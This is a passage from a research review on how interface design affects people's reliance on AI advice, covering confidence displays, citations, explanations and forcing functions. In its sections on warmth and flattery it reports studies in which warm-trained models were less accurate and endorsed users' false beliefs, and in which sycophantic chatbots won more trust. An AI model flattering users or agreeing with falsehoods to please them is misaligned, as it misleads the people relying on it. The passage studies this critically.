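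The case that human-likeness causes over-reliance is therefore weaker than it would seem from the Iris experiment alone. Lee and See's advice to evaluate human-like features carefully still seems right, because the effects vary so much between experiments.

### Longer explanations and confident wording

A language model's manner comes mostly from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chance that a model's answer was right with the chance implied by the model's internal probabilities and the chance people gave it after reading the model's explanation. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice on academic subjects or short trivia.

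The models' internal probabilities contained useful information that the explanations did not convey. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models had assigned the right one a higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. People had more confidence in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

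People were also too confident overall in the models' answers to the multiple-choice questions. With GPT-3.5, the gap between their confidence and the model's accuracy averaged about 29 percentage points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. Part of this gap may be due to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, including many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People who expected a more ordinary mix would therefore have overestimated the models. The choice of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

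In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure. The explanations were long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short, or only the statement of confidence, which was about nine words. People were more confident in the answers when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations than with the nine-word statements.

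Wording did help when it matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in which low-confidence answers happened to have doubtful wording and high-confidence answers had confident wording. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So a system's tone can be informative if it varies with the system's reliability. People who used such a system for weeks might learn to pay more attention to its tone, or might stop noticing it.

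Wording that matched the model's confidence improved people's judgement of its answers, but it did not help them answer more multiple-choice questions correctly, because they had only their own knowledge to fall back on. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing which answers to doubt is more useful to someone who can look them up or ask an expert.

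### Citations that few people check

A citation lets people check an answer, but it also makes the answer look well supported to people who never check. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tried to separate the two effects. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which had zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations to pages that a web search had found for that answer, while others saw citations to random pages from earlier participants' questions.

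Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant. The effects were small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The tests also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, so the results are less certain than they look.

Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. In their regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less, a gain of only about 0.13 over no citations. They do not report a test of whether that gain differs from zero. When people had checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than people trusted answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference).

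More worryingly, people checked citations for fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, although they only had to move the mouse over a citation to see its web address. People who did check tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because they checked the answers they already doubted. After checking a random citation, people did not trust the chatbot's later answers significantly less. An irrelevant source should make people more wary of the whole system, but they seem to have treated it as a problem with one answer, or not noticed it.

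The study did not record whether the answers were right, so it cannot show whether citations caused people to accept errors. But people trusted answers with relevant citations more than answers with random ones, which shows that some of them noticed the difference between good evidence and bad.

### Models trained to be warm

Training a language model to change its tone also changes the system that produces its answers, whereas adding a name or a citation can leave the answers unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models on answers rewritten in a warmer style. The rewriting instructions called for caring language, reassurance and the familiarity of a trusted friend. They also included the rule "Preserve all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content without change."

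The warmer models nonetheless had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks that included factual questions and medical advice. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user's message expressed sadness. Their scores on standard tests of ability held up, so a developer who looked only at those tests could have missed the problem.

One possible explanation is that models learn from human writing, in which people who want to be kind often avoid contradicting each other. Training a model to sound kind may then also make it less willing to correct the user. Kindness and reluctance to correct went together in these models, but they do not have to. A nurse can comfort a frightened patient and still tell him that his home remedy will not work.

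This experiment measured the models' errors but did not measure people's trust. If a warmer tone also makes people more trusting, users will be more likely to accept answers that are less accurate.

### Flattery and users' ratings

Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured users' reactions in a live experiment. People discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either took their side or did not. The table gives the average effect of the model that took their side, in points on the rating scales, after adjusting for factors such as people's personality and general attitude to AI.

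| Rating | Effect of flattery |
|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +1.06 |
| How likely they were to repair the relationship | −0.51 |
| How likely they were to use the model again | +0.51 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.38 |
| Trust in the model's moral character | +0.31 |
| Trust in the model's performance | +0.30 |

People therefore thought more highly of a model that made them surer of themselves and less willing to reconcile. This does not prove that the flattering advice was wrong, because personal conflicts have no agreed correct answer to check it against, and some people presumably were in the right. But if two flatmates who have fallen out each ask the same flattering chatbot who was more to blame, it will tell each of them that the other was. At least one of those answers must be wrong, yet both flatmates will probably trust the chatbot more than before.

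### Why user ratings can reward manner over accuracy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, developers show people several answers, ask which they prefer, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this as one reason why models write overconfident explanations, since people tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones. Another reason they suggest, which does not involve ratings, is that once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

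Ratings can reward accuracy only when raters notice errors. Suppose users give an answer 4 out of 5 if they notice nothing wrong with it and 1 if they notice an error, and a warm tone adds 0.1 to every rating. A plain model is wrong in 10% of its answers and a warm one in 15%. If users notice a share *s* of the errors, the average ratings are:

plain model = 4 − (0.10 × *s* × 3)

warm model = 4.1 − (0.15 × *s* × 3)

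If users notice one error in five, the plain model scores 3.94 and the warm one 4.01, so the company releases the warm model even though it makes 50% more errors. If users noticed every error, the plain model would score higher, at 3.70 to 3.65. In this example, the warm model scores higher unless users notice more than two thirds of the errors.

These numbers are invented, but the car-buying experiment described earlier suggests that people can miss most errors, since none of the language-model tool's users caught its error. Raters with time and expert knowledge will notice more. Ratings are also more informative for tasks where errors are easy to see, such as code that fails to run, than for advice about a quarrel or a medicine.

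Developers of displays had much the same problem before language models existed. Smallman and St. John describe a feedback loop in which users ask for realism, designers share their intuition, and better graphics make realism ever easier to provide. Everyone involved can be sincere, but users are reporting what they like, and nobody has measured how well they perform with the displays.

### When a familiar manner helps

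Like ease of use, a familiar manner might reduce under-reliance. Waytz and colleagues point out that even the best technology does little good if people won't use it. A self-driving car that drives more safely than its owner doesn't help an owner who is too nervous to switch it on. For that owner, a name and a calm voice could prevent accidents, even though they aren't evidence of how well the car drives. People who find a page of figures intimidating, or who have never used such a system, may gain the most.

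The evidence for this benefit is indirect. The participants in the Iris experiment had agreed to try the car, and the researchers did not test whether a voice would persuade people who would otherwise have refused. The benefit also depends on friendliness not reducing accuracy. Suppose that 60 of 100 people use an advice system that is right 90% of the time, and the other 40 rely on their own judgement, which is right 70% of the time. On average, 82 people will be right on a question that everyone faces. A friendlier version that attracts 20 more users raises this to 86 if it is equally accurate. If the friendliness lowers its accuracy to 85%, as training for warmth might, the total falls back to 82. The 20 new users are then better off, but the 60 existing users get worse advice.

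## Experiments that show users how reliable the system is

Some designers give users evidence about whether a system's answers are right, rather than making the system friendlier. They show a confidence estimate, an explanation of how the system reached its answer, or a way to check it. Of everything people call usability, this evidence should have the best chance of helping users tell right answers from wrong ones, because it can differ between the two.

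The evidence users see may be about the system in general, like the 80% figure in the earlier four-interface example, or about a single case. Only evidence about the case gives people a reason to accept one answer and reject another.

### Early evidence from icing, camouflage and driving

When ice builds up on an aircraft, the pilot has to work out whether it is on the wings or the tail, because the right responses are nearly opposite and the wrong one can make the aircraft stall. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an automated aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence.

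The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. Both their behaviour and their judgement of the system therefore improved, which mostly did not happen in the later experiments with AI advice. Their expertise probably helped, as did the aircraft's handling, which gave them a second source of evidence about whether the aid was right.

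In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with the help of an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable. A general explanation of why the aid might err made them trust and rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted. The explanation seems to have led the students to excuse the aid's mistakes without helping them spot those mistakes.

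Advance information also protects trust in automated cars. In two driving-simulator experiments, people rated their trust several times during a first automated drive on a motorway. Their trust rose while the car drove well, dipped after a malfunction, and recovered as the car drove on without further errors. In the second experiment, some people learned beforehand why malfunctions can happen and what the car would do about them, and their trust did not dip.

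Steady trust can be sensible, since a driver who already expects occasional malfunctions learns little from seeing one. But the evidence comes only from questionnaires, so it cannot show whether the better-informed drivers watched the road more carefully or took over at better moments.

### Confidence scores for AI advice

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether showing people an AI model's confidence in each prediction would help them use its advice. Seventy-two online workers looked at census data on 40 people and guessed whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. After each guess, they chose between their own answer and the model's. Some workers also saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. This stated confidence matched the model's actual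 accuracy very closely.

When participants could not see the model's confidence scores, they switched to its answer about equally often whatever its confidence. When they could see the scores, they switched more often if the model was over 80% confident, and perhaps slightly less often if it was under 60%. This was true even of participants who had to decide whether to hand over the decision without seeing the model's answer. The scores therefore led participants to rely on the model more in cases where it was more reliable, as designers would hope, but did not make their final decisions significantly more accurate.

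Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. Cases that were hard for the model were usually hard for people too, and the model was more accurate than they were at every level of its confidence. So people who overrode a low-confidence prediction replaced it with a guess that was no more likely to be right. When the model's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already.

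Steyvers and colleagues found the same limit with confidence-matched wording, and a little arithmetic shows how it depends on the user's own skill. Suppose a model is right in 55% of the yes/no cases in which it reports low confidence, and that its errors are unrelated to the user's. When the two disagree, the chance that the model is the one that is right is

a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

where *a* is the model's accuracy on these cases and *h* is the user's. If the user is right 50% of the time, the model is right in 55% of their disagreements, and she should still side with it. If she is right 70% of the time, the model is right in only 34% of them, and she should keep her own answer. The same honest warning is useless to the first user and valuable to the second.

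Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding a person's marital status from the model and telling those participants it was missing. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the model was nearly as accurate without it (83% on a standard test, against 84%). They also showed nine people a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. The chart had no detectable effect on when people switched, but nine people are far too few to establish whether it has one.

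### When the score itself is wrong

An inaccurate confidence score can do more harm than having no score. Suppose a system gives 100 answers and 80 are right. As in the earlier example of checking, an accepted error costs 20 units and a check costs 1 and always finds the error, so checking pays whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. A user who believes the score will then check every answer with a stated confidence below 95%:

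| Score | What the user sees | Answers she checks | Errors she catches | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% on every answer | 100 | 20 of 20 | 100 |
| Informative | 98% on 50 answers (49 right), 62% on 50 (31 right) | 50 | 19 of 20 | 70 |
| Inflated | 99% on the first 50 of these, 96% on the other 50 | 0 | 0 of 20 | 400 |
| Scrambled | 98% on 50 answers (40 right), 62% on 50 (40 right) | 50 | 10 of 20 | 250 |

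The flat score is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the answers marked 80% are right, but it does not help her choose which answers to check. She would do just as well with no score if she knew the system's overall accuracy. The informative score halves her effort, but she misses one error.

The other two scores leave her worse off than no score at all. The inflated score still ranks the answers correctly, so its designers could fix it by lowering its numbers to match past results. This adjustment would not help the scrambled score, because answers marked 98% are right no more often than answers marked 62%.

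In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to misleading confidence labels. They had 184 people answer each of 20 logic puzzles alone, then again with advice from a simulated AI system, which was right on 10 of the puzzles. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. The label matched the advice on eight puzzles (high confidence for right advice or low for wrong advice) and was reversed on seven.

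People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by only 2 points on those with mismatched ones. Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels well calibrated, but these labels were never wrong, whereas a well-calibrated system that reports 90% confidence is wrong one time in ten. A real confidence display would therefore probably raise accuracy by less than 20 points.

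Every participant also saw both kinds of label mixed together. Of the 15 labels that said high or low, 8 were accurate, barely better than chance. The labels were therefore close to the scrambled score, but participants still followed them. The order of the puzzles may have encouraged this, because the first three included no wrong advice and no misleading labels.

Confidence labels that did not match the accuracy of the advice did harm both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. Fregosi and colleagues used an index that equals 1 when harmful and helpful responses are equally common and is higher when harmful ones are more common. For people who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, the index was 0.14 when the advice was labelled low confidence and 0.46 when it was labelled high confidence. For people who started with a wrong answer and then saw right advice,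 it was 0.54 with a high-confidence label and 6.29 with a low-confidence label. By this measure, labelling right advice as low confidence did more harm than labelling wrong advice as high confidence.

Participants rated advice with high confidence as more useful than advice with low confidence (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). The ratings depended much less on whether the labels matched (2.21 against 2.09). A company that adjusted its labels to please users would therefore probably set them too high.

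### Whole answers, reasoning steps or single words

A language model's answer can contain several claims, some much more doubtful than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how detailed a display of this uncertainty should be. They asked eight hard medical questions of 192 people who had degrees but didn't work in medicine. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

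One group saw no uncertainty information and another saw a single bar for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning, with a figure for each step, and a fourth saw each word shaded according to how unsure the model had been about it. The table gives the estimated rates at which people accepted the answers:

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination |
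|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Single words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

Shading the words made people agree with the model more often overall (73.0% of the time, against 67.4% with no display). But it raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same amount, so it did not help people tell them apart. People were worse at telling them apart with the single bar, but this may be chance, because the effect of an answer's correctness on whether people accepted it did not differ significantly between the displays. The accuracy of people's final answers also did not differ significantly, and was between 62% and 66% in every group.

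The reasoning diagram mainly reduced how much people checked. Those who saw it opened a link on 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without looking elsewhere. This would save effort if the diagram's figures were accurate, but language models are often overconfident about wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately kept such cases in the experiment.

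The word-level figures measure how much more probability the model gave one word than the alternatives, so they can indicate uncertainty between two harmless synonyms but none about a false dose. Coloured highlighting worked better in the car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, where it marked only the numbers that decided the choice. The displays in the medical experiment also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the results do not isolate the effect of how fine-grained the displays were.

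### Explanations that make a case for the answer

Unlike a confidence score, an explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer, and in theory a user who can see bad reasons will reject a bad answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested this with about 100 people in each condition. Some judged whether beer reviews or Amazon book reviews were mostly positive, and others answered reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, which gave each a good chance of correcting the other's mistakes.

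People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people without help. When the words that had most influenced the AI were also highlighted, people judged 88% correctly. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

On the beer reviews and the law school questions, there were two opposite effects behind this lack of improvement. Explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This is hardly surprising on the law school questions, because people saw a concise, plausible argument whether the AI was right or wrong. The researchers could not find a program that wrote reasonable explanations, so one of them shortened the explanations of the right answers in a preparation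 book and wrote similar arguments for the wrong answers.

Bansal and colleagues also tested an adaptive version, which gave reasons for the AI's second most likely answer as well as its first when the AI was unsure. People agreed with these uncertain recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. As in the income task, people who had reason to doubt the AI still had to work out the right answer themselves.

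More recent work has not overturned the finding. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy rose to 49.8% when they saw an AI's answer. After they also saw an explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, although they became more confident. If the AI had been right about 76% of the time, as it had been in the past, they could have done much better by always following it.

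### Explanations that expose the error

Explanations reduced over-reliance in the harder mazes that Vasconcelos and colleagues used. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI named the right one 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line from the start to the exit it had chosen. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. The explanations seem to have helped because a person could find the error by following the line.

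Only mazes of 50 by 50 squares were hard enough for the line to make a measurable difference. Other participants got the same path in words, such as "left, up, right". They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who had no explanation, presumably because tracing a long list of directions through a maze is nearly as tedious as solving it. In this experiment, the easier display improved reliance even though it contained the same information as the written directions.

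In another study, the line either stopped at a wall or turned blue after crossing one, and over-reliance fell further. Only 16 people saw the first version and 15 the second. Most AI systems could not give such a clear signal, because software that can detect an illegal move can usually avoid making it.

The mazes were also a favourable test because the researchers always drew the path that led to the AI's answer, so the explanation faithfully showed any mistake. By contrast, a language model that gives a wrong diagnosis may justify it with an explanation that sounds reasonable in every sentence.

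### Explanations, sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared how explanations and sources affect reliance on AI answers. In August 2024, 308 Americans each answered eight factual questions that had two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from "Theta", supposedly a new AI system. The participants did not know that half of these answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

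| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The negative figures arise because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers usually seemed more plausible. The differences between the rows are more informative than their absolute levels.

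Explanations made people accept both right and wrong answers more often, while sources made them accept right answers more often and wrong answers less often. But participants opened no links in about three quarters of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the system's answer was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if they didn't.

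Participants chose whether to click the links, so clicking may not have caused the whole difference. Even when they checked an answer that was wrong, they accepted it 63% of the time. The links were also better than users can always expect, since all were real and most led to accurate, relevant pages. Participants could not search the web themselves, which may have made them more likely to use the links.

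Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how accurate the system is. In this experiment, adding one made people accept 6.5 points more of the right answers and 8.7 points more of the wrong ones. If those figures held for other systems, and if both kinds of mistake did equal harm, explanations would improve decisions on balance when

6.5 × *p* > 8.7 × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of the system's answers that are right. This is true when *p* is above about 57%. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the threshold rises to 87%. A very accurate system might therefore do better with both, although people would catch fewer of its errors. The calculation assumes that people would react to an accurate system as they did to Theta, which is uncertain.

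Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictions, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions to questions at random, so other features of these questions may explain some of the difference.

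### When an explanation helps

These results are less contradictory than they look. What matters is what the user could find in the explanation when the advice was wrong, and how much effort it took to find it:

| Help for the user | What it contained when the advice was wrong | Effort needed | Acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through a large maze | A line crossing a wall | Low | Fell |
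| The same path in words | The same mistake, but hard to see | High | No measurable change |
| Argument for a law school answer | A plausible argument | High | Rose |
| Paragraph from a language model | Usually a plausible account | Varied | Rose slightly |
| Links to accurate pages | Facts that could contradict the answer | Moderate | Fell |

An explanation seems to reduce over-reliance when it exposes a mistake that the user can recognise with less effort than doing the task. An explanation that only supports the answer gives people another reason to accept that answer, right or wrong. This fits the cost-benefit account of checking and the experiment by Irons and colleagues, in which people caught fewer errors with written justifications than with paragraphs from the article.

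The account explains the results from Bansal and colleagues' review tasks less well. In both tasks, users could see the whole review, and the highlights worked the same way. Yet when the AI was wrong, highlighting made people less accurate on beer reviews and about 5 percentage points more accurate on book reviews.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were mostly obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less. Participants' own descriptions partly support this, as 30% of those judging book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% of those judging beer reviews. Many people also used the highlights to skim, which saves time but could easily lead someone to miss a negative last sentence in a review that begins with praise. The effect of an explanation therefore depends partly on what the user already knows, as well as on its design.

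Sources are the most promising of these aids for language models because the pages they lead to do not depend on the model's reasoning. But people have to open them, and the pages have to be accurate. An interface could show the relevant sentence next to the claim so that people would not have to open the page, but the source could still be wrong, or the model could pick the one sentence that seems to agree with it.

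### Lower trust without different behaviour

Even good evidence may change people's opinion of a system without changing how they use it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that breaks a language model's answers into separate claims and matches them with claims and evidence in scientific papers. It shows which of the model's claims are unsupported and which of the papers' claims the answer leaves out.

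Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and, for another, a simpler interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers. Both tasks involved improving a draft of about 300 words that a language model had written about plans for Mars missions.

| Measure | Simpler interface | PaperTrail | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (out of 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
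| Rated usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |
| Confidence in their own edited text (out of 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Reliance (1 = no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |

People trusted the model less with PaperTrail but kept about as much of its text. Many blamed the time limit. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes for each task, and the system was slow. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". In terms of the checking rule, PaperTrail may have made errors seem more likely while leaving people too little time to check for them.

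The researchers' measure of reliance could also hide a real improvement. They counted the words people had added, deleted or replaced, ignoring common words such as "the", divided this by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1. Suppose a draft contains 200 words that count and one false number. Someone who corrects only that number scores 0.995, or almost complete reliance, while someone who rewrites half of the draft to improve the style but leaves the false number in place scores about 0.5. To find out whether PaperTrail helped, researchers would need to plant known errors in the drafts and count how many remained after editing.

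It is also unclear whether the evidence caused the fall in trust. People who rated PaperTrail as less usable also trusted the model less, with a correlation of 0.73, so some may have just been annoyed by a cluttered screen. The correlation was almost the same with the simpler interface (0.74). If clutter did lower trust, it would presumably lower it for good and bad models alike.

Disclosing a system's weaknesses does not always lower trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK a system that assesses photographs of skin lesions for signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person rated the system's predictions for 15 lesions. For each lesion, they saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction.

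Before participants began, one group received only basic information. Three other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. A fifth group saw both kinds of example and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal, even though the lesion was the same.

The people who knew about this weakness trusted the individual predictions slightly more than those with only basic information, at 0.73 against 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they had also seen examples that the other group had not, and their trust did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the same examples without the warning. The experiment therefore does not show that the warning itself had any effect. It may have made the system seem honest, much as an explanation for the aid's errors reassured the students looking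 for camouflaged soldiers.

Ventura and colleagues also compared people's trust ratings with several measures of the system's performance. The set of lesions people saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and these measures, while the introductory information explained about 3%. People's trust did not become better calibrated as they worked through the 15 lesions.

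That is understandable, because the participants did not know which lesions were melanomas and so could not tell which predictions were wrong. They had only the system's own scores and map, and a short lesson in recognising skin cancer. The researchers also recorded only ratings, so nobody knows whether the warning would have changed anyone's decision to see a doctor.

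## Experiments that make users think before accepting advice

Links, confidence scores and explanations help only people who look at them, and many don't. Some designers make people do something before they can accept an answer. These required steps, called cognitive forcing functions, come from medicine, where hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt doctors who settle on a diagnosis too quickly. The steps deliberately make a system less convenient, so experiments with them test whether ease of use conflicts with appropriate reliance.

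### Finding the carbohydrates on a plate

In the best-known experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, the workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour.

A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another, which was actually low in carbohydrates. Some people saw its suggestions with ordinary explanations, which gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each replacement. Others had one of three forcing designs:

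- they answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer
- they waited 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image
- they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

A comparison group had no AI. Each person used two of the designs, with 12 scored questions for each.

| Result | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
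| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Making users think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance, but on questions the AI got wrong, these users still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all questions, results did not differ significantly between this approach and ordinary explanations.

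The averages suggest why. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, which implies that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the wrong suggestions but lowered it by about 5 on the right ones, which were three times as common. Vasconcelos and colleagues also say that forcing reduced reliance on correct predictions in this experiment.

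If those rates held for other systems, forcing would lead to more correct decisions only when the AI was correct less than about 79% of the time. If missing one of the AI's errors did five times as much harm as rejecting a correct suggestion, the threshold would be 95%. These figures are rough because the 5-point loss is inferred from rounded averages and may be partly due to chance.

### Did people dislike the designs that helped them?

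Buçinca and colleagues' comparison of the designs only weakly supports their statement that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. On five-point scales, people rated forcing as more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 against 2.64), a significant difference. They also trusted the AI slightly less with forcing (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They found the task about equally difficult either way, and they clearly preferred forcing to having no AI.

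The claim rests mostly on the correlation that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. The design may not have caused this, since someone who never notices the AI's mistakes has no reason to think less of it. People who liked the system more were also worse at finding the right ingredient when the AI was right, which a trade-off between comfort and vigilance does not explain. Perhaps some participants clicked through the task carelessly and rated everything highly, although the researchers had already excluded 49 recruits who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate.

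Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by their need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient to replace by 21 points among people high in this trait and by 17 points among people low in it. The gap was wider for answers that also gave the best replacement, which rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group. Only the high group's gain on this second measure was significant, but the researchers tested the groups separately, so the result does not establish that one group gained more than the other.

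People with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy mental effort, gained more from forcing but also liked it less. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44. Neither rating changed significantly among people with a low need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this group might therefore benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it.

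A later experiment makes this less promising. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. In *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) treats when such prompts work in practice as an open question.

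### Questioning an AI's plan

Many AI systems now write a plan before they produce a long document, and a bad step in the plan can spoil everything that follows. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing functions help people notice these errors. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, people saw a plan and a draft prepared in advance with GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained an error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

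One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A second had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether each participant had identified the error or correctly found none.

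According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively. The group with that prompt did have the lowest rate of over-reliance, but the rate was significantly lower only than the what-if group's, not the control group's. The main comparison therefore does not show that the prompt reduced over-reliance compared with no prompt.

An appendix reports the opposite order. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it puts accuracy at 33% with the assumptions prompt, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the what-if prompt. The researchers may have accidentally coded wrong answers as right ones in this analysis, because people were less accurate on tasks with errors in the main results but more accurate on them in the appendix. If the coding was backwards, the assumptions prompt reduced mistakes from 52% to 33%. But the appendix also gives two very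 different p-values for that comparison (0.002 and 0.33), so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

The study does show that people don't always resent extra steps. The overall mental load of the tasks did not differ significantly between the groups. In separate interviews, 12 people tried the assumptions prompt, the what-if prompt and no prompt, and 10 of them wanted at least one of the prompts in everyday AI tools. They may have been polite to the interviewer, and they had not yet had to answer the same question many times.

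### A warning, red highlights or a hidden answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways to make people more careful with a language model's advice. The 400 participants answered two reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone and then again after seeing advice prepared with GPT-4o.

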